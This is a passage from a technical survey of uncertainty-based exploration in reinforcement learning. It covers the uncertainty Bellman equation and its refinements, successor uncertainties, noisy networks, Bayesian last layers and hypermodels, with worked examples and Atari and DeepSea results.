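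The bound is useful only if the critic gives sensible values to untried actions. In their coloured-door test, Zanger and colleagues obtain these values by using the myopic score $u(s,a)$ as a prior. If the loss applies to the sum of the prior and the critic's trainable output, that output learns to correct for $u$ wherever there are data, while $u$ stays high at untried actions.

The table below compares the methods on the example, for a policy that takes $b$ after $R$. The scales differ, so only the comparison between the columns matters.

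| Measure of uncertainty | $L$ | $R$ followed by $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the value | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Novelty critic starting at zero | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| On-policy E-value | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Critic with count-based optimism | 0.19 | 9.1 |
| Critic with the myopic score as a prior | 0.19 | 1.0 |

The prior comes closest here because the episode ends after $b$. If $b$ led to an unexplored region, the prior would include only the novelty of $b$ and could greatly underestimate the uncertainty. The count-based term allows for the largest possible return beyond $b$, which would be safer in that case but is excessive when the episode ends at $b$.

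### A controlled comparison on Atari

Most papers on exploration bonuses change several things at once, including the learning algorithm and the amount of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) held these fixed in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each bonus to the reward of Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, and trained it for 200 million frames. They compared four bonuses (two kinds of pseudo-counts, the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation) against dithering and against NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights. They tuned all the methods except NoisyNets on Montezuma's Revenge and averaged their results on that game over five runs.

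On Montezuma's Revenge, dithering did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and often more. The best result, about 5,000 points, came from pseudo-counts with the simple 2016 density model. The newer bonuses did not significantly improve on it.

The benefit did not carry over to other games. On five of the six games considered hard to explore, dithering did about as well as the bonuses, and on Gravitar it did clearly better. On easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while curiosity and random network distillation matched dithering. Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that earlier progress on the hard games may have come from better learning algorithms instead of better exploration.

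The benchmark is less conclusive about random network distillation as Burda and colleagues designed it. Ali Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus, without the original paper's additional techniques, which they acknowledge were critical to its performance. They also used a discount factor of 0.99, although Burda and colleagues had found 0.999 much better for the game's rewards, and trained for about a tenth as many frames. Their result is strong evidence against attributing the high scores to the bonus alone, but it does not show that the complete method fails.

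Rashid and colleagues later offered a partial answer. They too compared several bonuses on the same type of agent, and found a large gain from making the agent optimistic about untried actions, which none of the bonuses in the 2019 benchmark did. But they tested only three environments, all with sparse rewards, so their results do not address the finding that bonuses can do harm on easy games. In 2026, Wahab and colleagues observed that most researchers still preferred simple methods such as dithering.

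### Novelty bonuses for language models

Researchers now also use exploration bonuses to train language models, where rewards are again sparse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that training for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer and gives no signal about the steps in between. Recent methods add a bonus but do not appear to train a novelty critic.

*REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies random network distillation to models that generate molecules as text. It adds the prediction error, multiplied by a constant, to the reward for the whole molecule. REINFORCE, the basic training method, learns from complete outputs, so even without a second value function, the bonus affects every choice that produced the molecule. The model still gets no bonus for a continuation that it has never sampled.

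*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) computes the same kind of bonus from a language model's internal activations, with one small predictor for each layer, while the model trains on mathematics problems. One comparison adds the bonus to the reward with a weight of 0.5 and appears to build on DAPO, which scores complete answers relative to other answers to the same problem and has no critic. If so, the bonus applies to all the steps of an answer together, and nothing predicts what novelty a given step might lead to.

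*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many words. It adds a capped entropy term to the advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces each choice. Because the term is added directly to the advantage, it affects only the current choice and does not pass back to earlier ones. Entropy also differs from epistemic uncertainty, because a model can spread probability evenly over words whose consequences it has learned well.

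## The uncertainty Bellman equation and its refinements, 2017–2025

A critic trained on $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ bonuses sums standard deviations along the agent's path, which overstates the uncertainty of the total because independent errors partly cancel. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead propagate variances, using an equation of the same form as the Bellman equation for values. An agent can then learn the uncertainty of its action-values with one extra network output rather than an ensemble.

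### One reward against a chain of rewards

O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions. The agent knows where each action leads but not the average rewards. The first action gives one reward with variance $\sigma^2$ and ends the episode. The second leads through a chain of $H$ states, each with an independent reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each action, the estimated value of the first has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Each estimated average reward in the chain has variance $\sigma^2/(Hn)$, and the $H$ variances sum to $\sigma^2/n$, so the two actions are equally uncertain.

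An agent that gives each state a bonus equal to the standard deviation gets $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the first action, but for the second it gets

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}},$$

which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. With $\sigma = 1$, $H = 10$ and 100 tries of each action, both values have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.32. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward to make the bonuses equal.

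In a simulation with $H = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, the single reward averaged 1 and the chain averaged 0 in total. Over 500 random seeds, the agent that propagated variances quickly identified the better action, while the agent that summed bonuses took much longer and lost more reward. The agents also chose actions differently. The first sampled a value for each action from a Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance, while the second added a bonus that also grew with the logarithm of time. The simulation therefore, unlike the algebra, doesn't isolate the effect of adding variances.

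### Deriving the upper bound

The agent holds beliefs about the average reward $\mu(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, and updates them by Bayes' rule. Each environment it considers possible has its own action-values under the policy $\pi$, so the beliefs also determine a variance for each action-value. The derivation bounds this variance, written $\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s,a)$, for episodes of $H$ steps without discounting. It starts from

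$$Q(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'|s')\,P(s'|s,a)\,Q(s',a').$$

If the beliefs about $(s,a)$ are independent of the beliefs about later pairs, and those about rewards are independent of those about transitions, the variance of the reward separates from the variance of the sum. Let $\bar P$ be the expected transition probability. The products $\pi\bar P$ add up to 1, so they can serve as the weights of an average. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality), which gives

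$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'}\pi P Q\Big) \le \sum_{s',a'}\pi \bar P\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(PQ)}{\bar P^2}.$$

Since $P$ and the later $Q$ are independent, $\mathrm{Var}(PQ) = \mathbb{E}[Q^2]\,\mathrm{Var}P + \bar P^2\,\mathrm{Var}Q$. Replacing $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]$ with the square of the largest possible value, $Q_{\max}^2$, yields the Bellman inequality

$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\bar P(s'|s,a)\,\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s',a'),$$

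$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\,\mu(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,P(s'|s,a)}{\bar P(s'|s,a)}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty.

The uncertainty Bellman equation replaces the inequality sign with an equals sign. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that it has a unique solution $u$, which is at least as large as the true variance at every pair. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where $u$ and the true variance are both zero. If $u$ is at least as large as the variance at one step, the inequality implies that the same holds at the step before.

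The theorem assumes that average rewards lie in a known range and that the agent never revisits a state within an episode. It also requires beliefs about different states to be independent. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2019) lists this as a separate assumption.

In an environment with loops, the uncertainty Bellman equation's supposed upper bound on variance can be far too low, because the equation assumes that the agent never revisits a state. Researchers usually treat this assumption as harmless, since one can count the same state at different time steps as different states. But the agent would then need independent beliefs about these copies, even though they share the same unknown reward. For example, suppose an action always returns the agent to the same state, and the average reward has variance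 $v$. The value is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its variance is $100v$. The discounted form of the equation, in which $\gamma$ enters squared, gives only $v/(1-\gamma^2) \approx 5.3v$, because it treats the same error as a new one on each pass. A bootstrapped ensemble can avoid this mistake because each member uses the same reward estimate on every pass.

### Training a second output

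In a table with Gaussian rewards of variance $\sigma_r^2$ and a standard prior for the transition probabilities, the local uncertainty is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2\,k}{n(s,a)},$$

where $k$ is the number of next states the agent can reach. It is a constant divided by the visit count, and its square root is the familiar $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ bonus. The constant is large: with $\sigma_r^2 = 1$, $Q_{\max} = 10$ and two possible next states, it is 201. Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, note that the exact constant is too loose in most cases, so in practice researchers choose it by trial.

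A deep network has no visit counts, but its last layer is usually linear, so $Q(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. If the features were fixed and the training targets were independent with variance 1, the covariance of the fitted weights would be $\Sigma_a = (\Phi_a^\top\Phi_a)^{-1}$, where the rows of $\Phi_a$ are the features of the states in which the agent took $a$. O'Donoghue and colleagues use

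$$\phi(s)^\top\,\Sigma_a\,\phi(s)$$

as the local uncertainty, up to a constant. When each state has its own feature, this is exactly $1/n$.

Suppose $\Sigma_a$ starts as the identity matrix and the agent then takes $a$ 100 times in states with features $(1,0)$. A state with these features now scores $1/101$, or 0.0099, while a state with features $(0,1)$ still scores 1. A state with features $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores $0.64/101 + 0.36 = 0.37$, roughly the score it would have if the agent had taken $a$ twice in that state and never in any other.

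The network learns its features from the task, so it can ignore a changing background and represent small details that matter, such as the ball in Breakout. This could make the agent less likely to pursue irrelevant novelty than one that relies on visit counts. But the calculation leaves out uncertainty about the features, and before the agent has found any reward, the network gets little signal for learning useful ones.

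The network's second output, $u(s,a)$, learns to predict the accumulated uncertainty. Its training target is

$$y = \phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\,\phi(s) + \gamma^2\,u(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. Training this output does not change the layers it shares with the action-values, so it cannot disturb them. At each step, the agent draws an independent standard Gaussian number $\zeta_b$ for each action $b$ and takes the action with the highest $Q(s,b) + \beta\zeta_b\sqrt{u(s,b)}$. The whole addition slowed DQN by only about 10%.

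The second output has the same problem with untried actions as a novelty critic. In the $L$/$R$ example, the exact solution gives $R$ the correct variance of 0.82 for a policy that takes the untried action $b$ after $R$. But the training target for $R$ uses the second output at $b$, which has not been trained on any data for $b$. If this output is near zero, the estimated variance for $R$ is 0.0099, so $R$ looks more certain than $L$, whose variance is 0.018. The local formula would give $b$ a high score, since $\Sigma_b$ is still at its starting value. Adding this score to the output as a prior, as Zanger and colleagues later did with their myopic score, would restore the 0.82.

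### Results on Atari

O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced dithering in DQN with this exploration method and trained the agent on 57 Atari games, with three runs of 200 million frames per game. One version used the one-step target above. Another accumulated local uncertainty over 150 steps before each update, which spread the uncertainty to earlier states faster but made the targets noisier. For comparison, a third agent received the square root of the local uncertainty as a reward bonus. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of a human expert.

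| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with dithering | 79% | 689% | 21 |
| DQN with a reward bonus | 77% | 473% | 24 |
| Uncertainty equation, one step | 95% | 776% | 26 |
| Uncertainty equation, 150 steps | 126% | 440% | 35 |

The median is more informative because a single game, Atlantis, dominates the mean.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement over dithering on 51 of the 57 games. The appendix scores give this number if one takes the better of the two versions for each game. The 150-step version alone beat dithering on 49 games, tied on 2 and lost on 6, while the one-step version beat it on 41, so much of the gain depends on passing uncertainty back quickly. Each score is the best from any evaluation during training, which favours agents with unstable performance.

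The comparison with dithering is otherwise fairly well controlled, since the rest of DQN stayed the same. The agent with the reward bonus still needed dithering and learned from one-step targets, so the fairest comparison for it is with the one-step version. On Montezuma's Revenge, the one-step agent consistently scored about 500 points after 200 million frames. With a stronger exploration setting, the 150-step agent reached about 3,000 points after 500 million frames.

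O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the deep version as a heuristic. Atari games revisit states, the policy keeps changing, the local uncertainty is approximate, and the network does not solve the equation exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the second output bounds the variance in any of these games.

Imagawa and colleagues kept the equation but used the error of random network distillation as the local uncertainty, in an agent trained with PPO. In a small grid world with two tiles that gave noisy rewards, averaging 0.5 and 0.3, this agent learned faster than one that received the error as an ordinary bonus. Using exact visit counts instead of the error appeared to help further. In tests on six Atari games, Imagawa and colleagues report faster learning on Frostbite, but by a smaller margin than in the grid world.

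### Why correct variances may not help

Even with the correct variance for every action-value, an agent may explore no better than one that acts at random. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) traces this to how the agent draws its values. In the $L$/$R$ example, suppose all estimates are zero. The value of $R$ followed by $b$ has a standard deviation of 0.91, and the value of $L$ has a standard deviation of 0.13. If the agent draws one number from each distribution independently, the number for $R$ is higher exactly half the time, because both distributions are symmetric around zero. In the next state, the agent again prefers $b$ half the time. It therefore takes $R$ and then $b$ in a quarter of episodes, as often as an agent that picks actions at random.

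Janz and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that draws action-values independently, from symmetric distributions with the same centre for all actions in a state. By symmetry, any action is as likely to have the lowest draw as the highest, so it has the highest at most half the time. The agent therefore follows any particular sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$, however large the variances are.

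They confirmed this in a tree where the agent had to choose the right action $L$ times in a row to get a reward, and the right action varied by state. The uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random actions, whereas bootstrapped DQN solved large trees. An ensemble member that predicts a reward at the end of a path also assigns high values to the earlier actions on that path, so the agent follows a consistent plan. Independent draws lose this connection. The proof assumes equal centres, which is realistic before the agent has found any reward. High initial values could break the symmetry, but in neural networks their effect can fade quickly during training.

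Propagating uncertainty is not necessary for this kind of exploration either. An agent that multiplies every sampled value by ten makes the same choices, even though all its variances are a hundred times too large. Janz and colleagues developed a single-network method that preserves the dependence between action-values, and it beat the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 of 49 Atari games. The equation's scores in that comparison appear to come from its one-step version, which scored zero on Freeway, where the 150-step version did well.

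The objection applies to independent random draws, not to every use of the equation. Janz and colleagues accept that propagated variances are useful to an agent that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. In the example, this agent chooses $R$ because 0.91 is greater than 0.13, and then chooses $b$. Its behaviour depends on the size of the estimates, however, so a loose bound can make it explore the wrong places.

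### From an upper bound to the variance itself

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) reports that Markou and Rasmussen (2019) found that the original bound was loose and that this slowed learning in small tabular problems. The derivation introduces slack by using the largest possible value $Q_{\max}$ and by applying Jensen's inequality.

Zhou and colleagues removed $Q_{\max}$. They define the local uncertainty as

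$$w(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\Big[\mu(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bar V(s')\Big],$$

where $\bar V(s')$ is the expected value of the next state. For example, suppose an action with a known reward leads to one of two states, with expected values of 10 and 9. The probability of reaching the first has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01. With $Q_{\max} = 10$, the original local uncertainty is $100 \times (0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5) = 4$. The new one is only 0.01, because it makes little difference which state the agent reaches. Zhou and colleagues prove that the solution is still an upper bound and is tighter than the original.

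Their agent uses a single value network $V$ but still needs an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward. At each step of an imagined trajectory, network $j$ predicts a reward $r_j$ and a next state $s_j$, and the variance of $r_j + V(s_j)$ across the ensemble is the local uncertainty. Summing these variances backwards from the end of the trajectory gives an uncertainty estimate for every step. The agent uses these estimates both to explore and to avoid large policy changes where the model is unreliable. An imagined trajectory can include an action the agent has never tried, such as $b$, so this approach can also detect uncertainty there if the networks' predictions differ.

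Jensen's inequality still causes an overestimate when the next step is random. In the $L$/$R$ example, under a policy that picks $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, the variance of $R$ is 0.21, but both equations give 0.42. The value of $R$ includes half the value of $b$, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, but the equations divide it only by two.

Luis and colleagues correct this by changing the local term. For the value of a state under a policy, with known rewards, their equation is

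$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,\bar P(s'|s,a)\,U(s'),$$

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi,\bar P}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi,P}[V(s')]\big].$$

The first part of $u$ measures how much the expected value of the next state varies when the action and next state are random. The second subtracts the variation that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which environment it was in. Under similar assumptions to before, $U$ exactly equals the variance of the value. The local term is never larger than that of Zhou and colleagues, and the two are equal when the environment and the policy are deterministic, or when the next state's value is certain.

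A simplified version of their toy problem illustrates the correction. From $s_0$, the agent reaches $s_2$ with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7, and otherwise gets nothing. The value of $s_2$ is either 40 or 50. All four combinations are equally likely, and there is no discount. The value of $s_0$ is then 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.7. The equation of Zhou and colleagues gives $5.1 + 0.65 \times 25 = 21.3$, which is 36% too high. The corrected local term, which acts as a "reward" for uncertainty, can be negative. Here it is −0.6, and $-0.6 + 0.65 \times 25$ gives the correct variance of 15.7.

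This accuracy takes a lot of computation, because the second part of $u$ requires the value function of each possible environment. In the tabular case, Luis and colleagues sample $N$ environments and solve $N+2$ Bellman equations, whereas the looser method solves two. Their deep version trains $N$ models, $N$ value networks and another network for $U$, which is more networks than a plain ensemble of value networks needs. However, they report that it works well with small $N$ and is less sensitive to $N$ than the variance of the ensemble's own estimates is.

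The assumptions also fail in practice because neural networks generalise between states, which makes beliefs about different states dependent. The negative terms can then produce negative variances, so Luis and colleagues usually set negative local terms to zero. When the assumptions hold, setting them to zero gives an estimate between the exact variance and the earlier bound.

On DeepSea grids, over 1,000 episodes and five random seeds, Luis and colleagues' agent lost the least reward and coped best with larger grids. They allowed slightly negative local terms in this test because that improved the results. The agent also lost the least reward in a seven-room grid with random moves and loops, which break the assumption that states are not revisited. On a simulated pendulum with sparse rewards, an agent that averaged its value networks and ignored their disagreement was already a strong competitor.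 They say they cannot draw broad conclusions from their continuous-control experiments.

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, a longer version of the work by Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), identifies limits to using the exact equation with neural networks. It replaces the equation with an approximation that needs less computation and is easier to implement. Changing one parameter makes the agent seek uncertainty for exploration or avoid it for offline learning. Luis and colleagues report that the approximation outperforms other uncertainty estimates in both settings.

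### Distributions over whole value functions

Many agents repeatedly update a distribution over action-values and then use the result as the distribution of their next training targets. It isn't obvious that this process ever settles. Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, study it by applying the Bellman equation to a distribution over the whole table of action-values. Each round draws a table $Q'$ from the current distribution and computes

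$$Q = r + \gamma T^\pi Q' + \varepsilon,$$

where $T^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that represents local uncertainty. They prove that repeating this step leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. If the noise averages zero, the mean of the final distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation, and its covariance matrix satisfies

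$$\Sigma_Q = \gamma^2\,T^\pi\,\Sigma_Q\,(T^\pi)^\top + \Sigma_\varepsilon.$$

The transition probabilities appear twice in this formula, so they are squared in the variance. With the local variances from the $L$/$R$ example, the formula gives the correct value of 0.21 under the random policy.

The matrix also records how the errors of different action-values are related, which independent draws discard. Van der Vaart and colleagues show this with one state and two actions that both lead back to it, so the actions' values are strongly correlated. With $\gamma = 0.9$, equal action probabilities and independent noise of equal variance, the correlation is 0.68. But the matrix grows quickly. For 100 states with 4 actions each, there are only 400 variances, but the full matrix has 160,000 entries.

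The proof shows that the distribution converges, but not that it correctly describes the agent's uncertainty. The noise is new in each round, so the result is again $5.3v$ instead of $100v$ in the earlier example of an action that always returns to the same state. The formula also treats the estimated transition probabilities as certain.

Van der Vaart and colleagues also found a bias in agents that draw action-values at random and put the highest draw in the training target. If two actions are both worth 0 and their independent estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the higher draw averages 0.56. Bootstrapping then passes this error back to earlier actions. They address the bias by using one draw to select the action and a second, independent draw to supply its value, as double Q-learning does with two estimates.

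## Single Q-networks that represent their own uncertainty, 2016–2023

A bootstrapped ensemble gives an agent a few complete value functions, and the agent follows one for a whole episode. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers looked for ways to draw such functions from a single network. Most methods use random weights or a random extra input and treat the spread of the network's outputs as uncertainty. The spread measures value uncertainty only if it shrinks as data arrive and includes the agent's uncertainty about later steps.

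### Dropout, noisy weights and a Bayesian last layer

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, so that units don't rely too heavily on one another. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued that the predictions of a network with dropout approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior.

But the spread of these predictions does not depend on the amount of data. Osband and colleagues prove in their 2018 paper that copying every data point any number of times leaves the spread unchanged, because the average loss stays the same. They also analyze a network that predicts a single number as the sum of $d$ weights, each kept with probability $p$. After training, the standard deviation of its predictions is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(dp)}$ times their mean. For 20 weights and $p = 0.5$, that is 22% of the mean, however many observations the network was trained on. If the observations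 average zero, as rewards do before the agent has found any, the spread is zero even after a single observation.

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, let the network learn how much noise to add to each weight. A noisy layer replaces every weight and bias of an ordinary layer with $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent trains a separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each weight and bias. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes a version in which the agent redraws the noise after each update and draws it separately for the prediction and the target. Fortunato and colleagues report that noisy networks scored substantially higher than dithering on many Atari games, with little extra computation.

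Despite these gains, the noise does not measure uncertainty. When the prediction and the target have independent noise, the prediction's variance only adds to the expected squared error. Training therefore pushes that variance towards zero even if the target is very uncertain, as in the lemma of Osband and colleagues on independent targets.

Dropout and noisy weights don't require an ensemble, but neither passes uncertainty from later steps back to earlier ones. Neither worked on large versions of the DeepSea-style grids of Osband and colleagues, even after tuning.

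*Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) replaces the last layer of an ordinary Q-network with Bayesian linear regression. The regression fits the TD targets using the network's features $\phi(s)$ and gives a Gaussian distribution over the weights $w_a$ of each action. The agent samples weights from these distributions and takes the action with the highest resulting value, which is called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling. The main extra computation is occasionally inverting a 512 by 512 matrix, which takes less than a second.

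The resulting variance is $\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\phi(s)$, up to a constant, where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of the weights. This is the local uncertainty from the uncertainty Bellman equation, without the second output that accumulates it. It shrinks with data but ignores uncertainty about later steps, because the regression treats a TD target as an ordinary noisy label. In the $L$/$R$ example, $R$ gets a variance of 0.0099 even if the policy then takes the untried action $b$.

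Janz and colleagues found that this agent did no better than choosing actions at random in their tree, where it has to choose the right action many times in a row. It had solved similar problems in earlier papers, but there the same action was right in every state. They showed that in that case a network with a single positive feature solves a tree of any size in a median of one episode. The agent chooses the action with the larger weight in every state, so half of all draws pick the right action throughout, without any information about where the agent is. Environments such as DeepSea prevent this shortcut by varying the effect of each action between states.

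### Successor uncertainties

Janz and colleagues use posterior sampling over whole environments as their standard. Each possible environment has its own action-values, so an agent's beliefs about the environment imply a distribution over action-values. They define a method as propagating uncertainty if its action-values have the same mean and variance as this distribution at every state-action pair.

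The uncertainty Bellman equation is designed to meet this condition, but meeting it would not have helped in the tree, where the agent drew each value independently. Janz and colleagues therefore add a condition on behaviour, which they call posterior sampling policy matching. It requires the agent to follow each possible policy as often as it would if it drew an environment from its beliefs, computed the current policy's action-values in that environment, and took the best action in each state.

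Their method, successor uncertainties, satisfies both conditions under a simple model of the environment. It assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of features, $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, with the same unknown weights $w$ everywhere. The successor features $\psi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sum of all the features that the agent will meet from $(s,a)$ onwards:

$$\psi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s',a')\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w.$$

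If each pair has its own feature, $\psi(s,a)$ lists how often the agent expects to visit every pair, with later visits discounted. The features and successor features do not depend on $w$, so all the uncertainty comes from the rewards. A Bayesian linear regression of observed rewards on features gives $w$ a Gaussian distribution with covariance

$$\Sigma_w = \Big(\frac{1}{\theta}I + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

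where $\theta$ is the prior variance of the weights and $\beta$ the variance of the reward noise. The variance of an action-value is then $\psi^\top\Sigma_w\psi$, and the covariance of two action-values is $\psi(s,a)^\top\Sigma_w\psi(s',a')$. Unlike the Bayesian last layer, this regression uses rewards that the agent has actually received, so it never mistakes a guess about the future for data.

In the $L$/$R$ example, for a policy that takes $b$, the successor features of $R$ are 1 for $R$ and 0.9 for $b$. The rewards of these pairs have variances of 1/101 and 1, so the variance of $R$ is $1/101 + 0.81 = 0.82$, which is correct. The value of $R$ in $s_0$ and the value of $b$ in $s_1$ have a correlation of 0.99, since both depend mostly on the unknown reward of $b$. When the agent draws weights that give $R$ a high value, they nearly always give $b$ a high value too. With all estimates at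 zero, the agent takes $R$ and then $b$ in 47% of episodes, compared with 25% when it draws each value independently.

Sharing the weights also gives the correct variance for loops. For an action that always returns the agent to the same state, the successor features are 10 times the features when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the average reward has variance $v$, the value therefore has variance $100v$, whereas the uncertainty Bellman equation gives $5.3v$.

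However, the method treats the transitions it has seen as exact. If an action led to a dead end on its only try, the agent assumes it always will. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the uncertainty estimate too small.

### Training and results

The deep version uses one network, not an ensemble, to predict $\phi$ and $\psi$ for every action. Its loss is the sum of three squared errors, which are a TD error for the successor features, a prediction error for the reward and an ordinary TD error for the action-value. The third is redundant in theory but improved results. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one set of weights and uses it until the episode ends. On Atari, $\phi$ and $\psi$ have 64 entries per action, so the covariance matrix is only 64 by 64.

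Because the features change during training, the regression gives old data gradually less weight. With the setting used for Atari, an observation loses about 63% of its weight after 100,000 more observations. The agent can therefore become uncertain again about a part of the game that it knew well but has not visited for a long time.

In the tree experiments, successor uncertainties and bootstrapped DQN both solved large trees, but bootstrapped DQN, the strongest competitor, needed about 25 times as much computation for similar performance. In the version tuned for that larger budget, the prior functions had a weight of zero and all ten ensemble members trained on all the data, so the members differed only in their random starting weights.

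The values of the right actions along a path share many future rewards, so a draw that assigns high rewards to the far end of the path raises all of these values together. Janz and colleagues prove that an agent that has chosen correctly in every earlier state is therefore more likely than not to choose correctly in the next one. The proof assumes that the agent has explored at random so far and that the features are fixed. The chance of an exception falls exponentially with the number of visits to the state.

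On DeepSea, the learning time of successor uncertainties grew roughly as $N^{2.5}$, where $N$ is the grid size, while that of ensembles with prior functions grew as $N^3$. The curve fitted to successor uncertainties gives about 200 episodes for $N = 20$ and 11,000 for $N = 100$. Janz and colleagues took the ensemble curve from the 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues.

The Atari test covered 49 games, with 200 million frames of training and three runs per game. In the table's median column, 100% is human performance. The last two columns give raw scores on games with sparse rewards.

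| Agent | Median score | Games above human level | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor uncertainties | 209% | 38 | 0 | 1,422 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 160% | 33 | 100 | 213 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 107% | 25 | 499 | −15 |
| DQN with dithering | 100% | 24 | 0 | 163 |

Successor uncertainties beat bootstrapped DQN on 36 games and DQN on 42. The scores for the other agents come from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The bootstrapped agent also had no prior functions. Successor uncertainties scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, which is disappointing for a method designed for sparse rewards. One likely reason is that almost any features can predict zero reward, so the network has little to learn features from until it finds a reward. Janz and colleagues consider updates over several steps the most promising improvement.

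The method applies Bayesian linear regression to features from a neural network. Wahab and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is limited to linear function approximation, but this is true only of the regression.

### Successor features at untried actions

The correct variance of 0.82 for $R$ requires the right successor features at $b$, but the loss trains $\psi$ only at state-action pairs that the agent has tried, and it has never tried $b$. For a policy that takes $b$, the training target for $R$ is $\phi(s_0,R) + 0.9\,\psi(s_1,b)$, where the last term depends on the network's output for an input it has never trained on. If this output is near zero, $R$ looks more certain than $L$, as it does with the second output of the uncertainty Bellman equation.

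Generalisation can also make an untried action look familiar. The Atari network builds an action's successor features from a vector shared by all actions in a state and a vector specific to that action. Training on $a$ changes the shared vector, and therefore the prediction for $b$. The regression also assigns $b$ a large variance only if $\phi(s_1,b)$ differs from the features of the pairs that the agent has tried. Janz and colleagues did not test untried pairs separately, so it is unclear how much these errors matter in practice. Their results show that the errors did not prevent exploration on the tree and DeepSea.

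### Hypermodels

*Hypermodels for Exploration* (Dwaracherla, Lu et al., 2020) describes a more general way to get many networks from one set of parameters. A hypermodel takes a random vector $z$, called the index, and outputs the weights of a base network, so each index gives a different network. An ensemble is a special case in which the index picks one of $K$ stored sets of weights. In a linear hypermodel, the index is Gaussian and the weights are $a + Bz$, where the vector $a$ and the matrix $B$ are learned.

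To make the networks disagree where data are scarce, the method stores a random vector $a_i$ of length 1 with each observation $y_i$. The network with index $z$ then trains towards $y_i + \sigma a_i^\top z$, so every index has its own noisy copy of the data. A second loss term keeps each network close to its starting weights. Ignoring this term, suppose the network only has to estimate an average from $n$ observations. Its estimate is the mean of the noisy observations, and the variance over indices is

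$$\sigma^2\,\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\Big\|^2.$$

The vectors point in independent random directions, so this averages $\sigma^2/n$, by the same cancellation as in coin-flip networks.

A linear hypermodel does not save parameters compared with an ensemble of similar precision. In the example, the relative standard error of the variance is about $\sqrt{2/d}$ for an index with $d$ entries, however many indices the agent draws. A hypermodel with a 10-entry index is therefore about as precise as an ensemble with 11 members, and if it is unrestricted, both have 11 times as many parameters as the base network.

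An ensemble of 11 can produce at most 11 different actions before its next update, while a hypermodel can combine the columns of $B$ in unlimited ways. Dwaracherla and colleagues report that hypermodels achieve behaviour that would otherwise require an ensemble of hundreds or thousands of members. They also tested an exploration rule that weighs an action's expected loss against the information it provides. This rule needs many different samples, and it did substantially better than Thompson sampling with a neural-network hypermodel.

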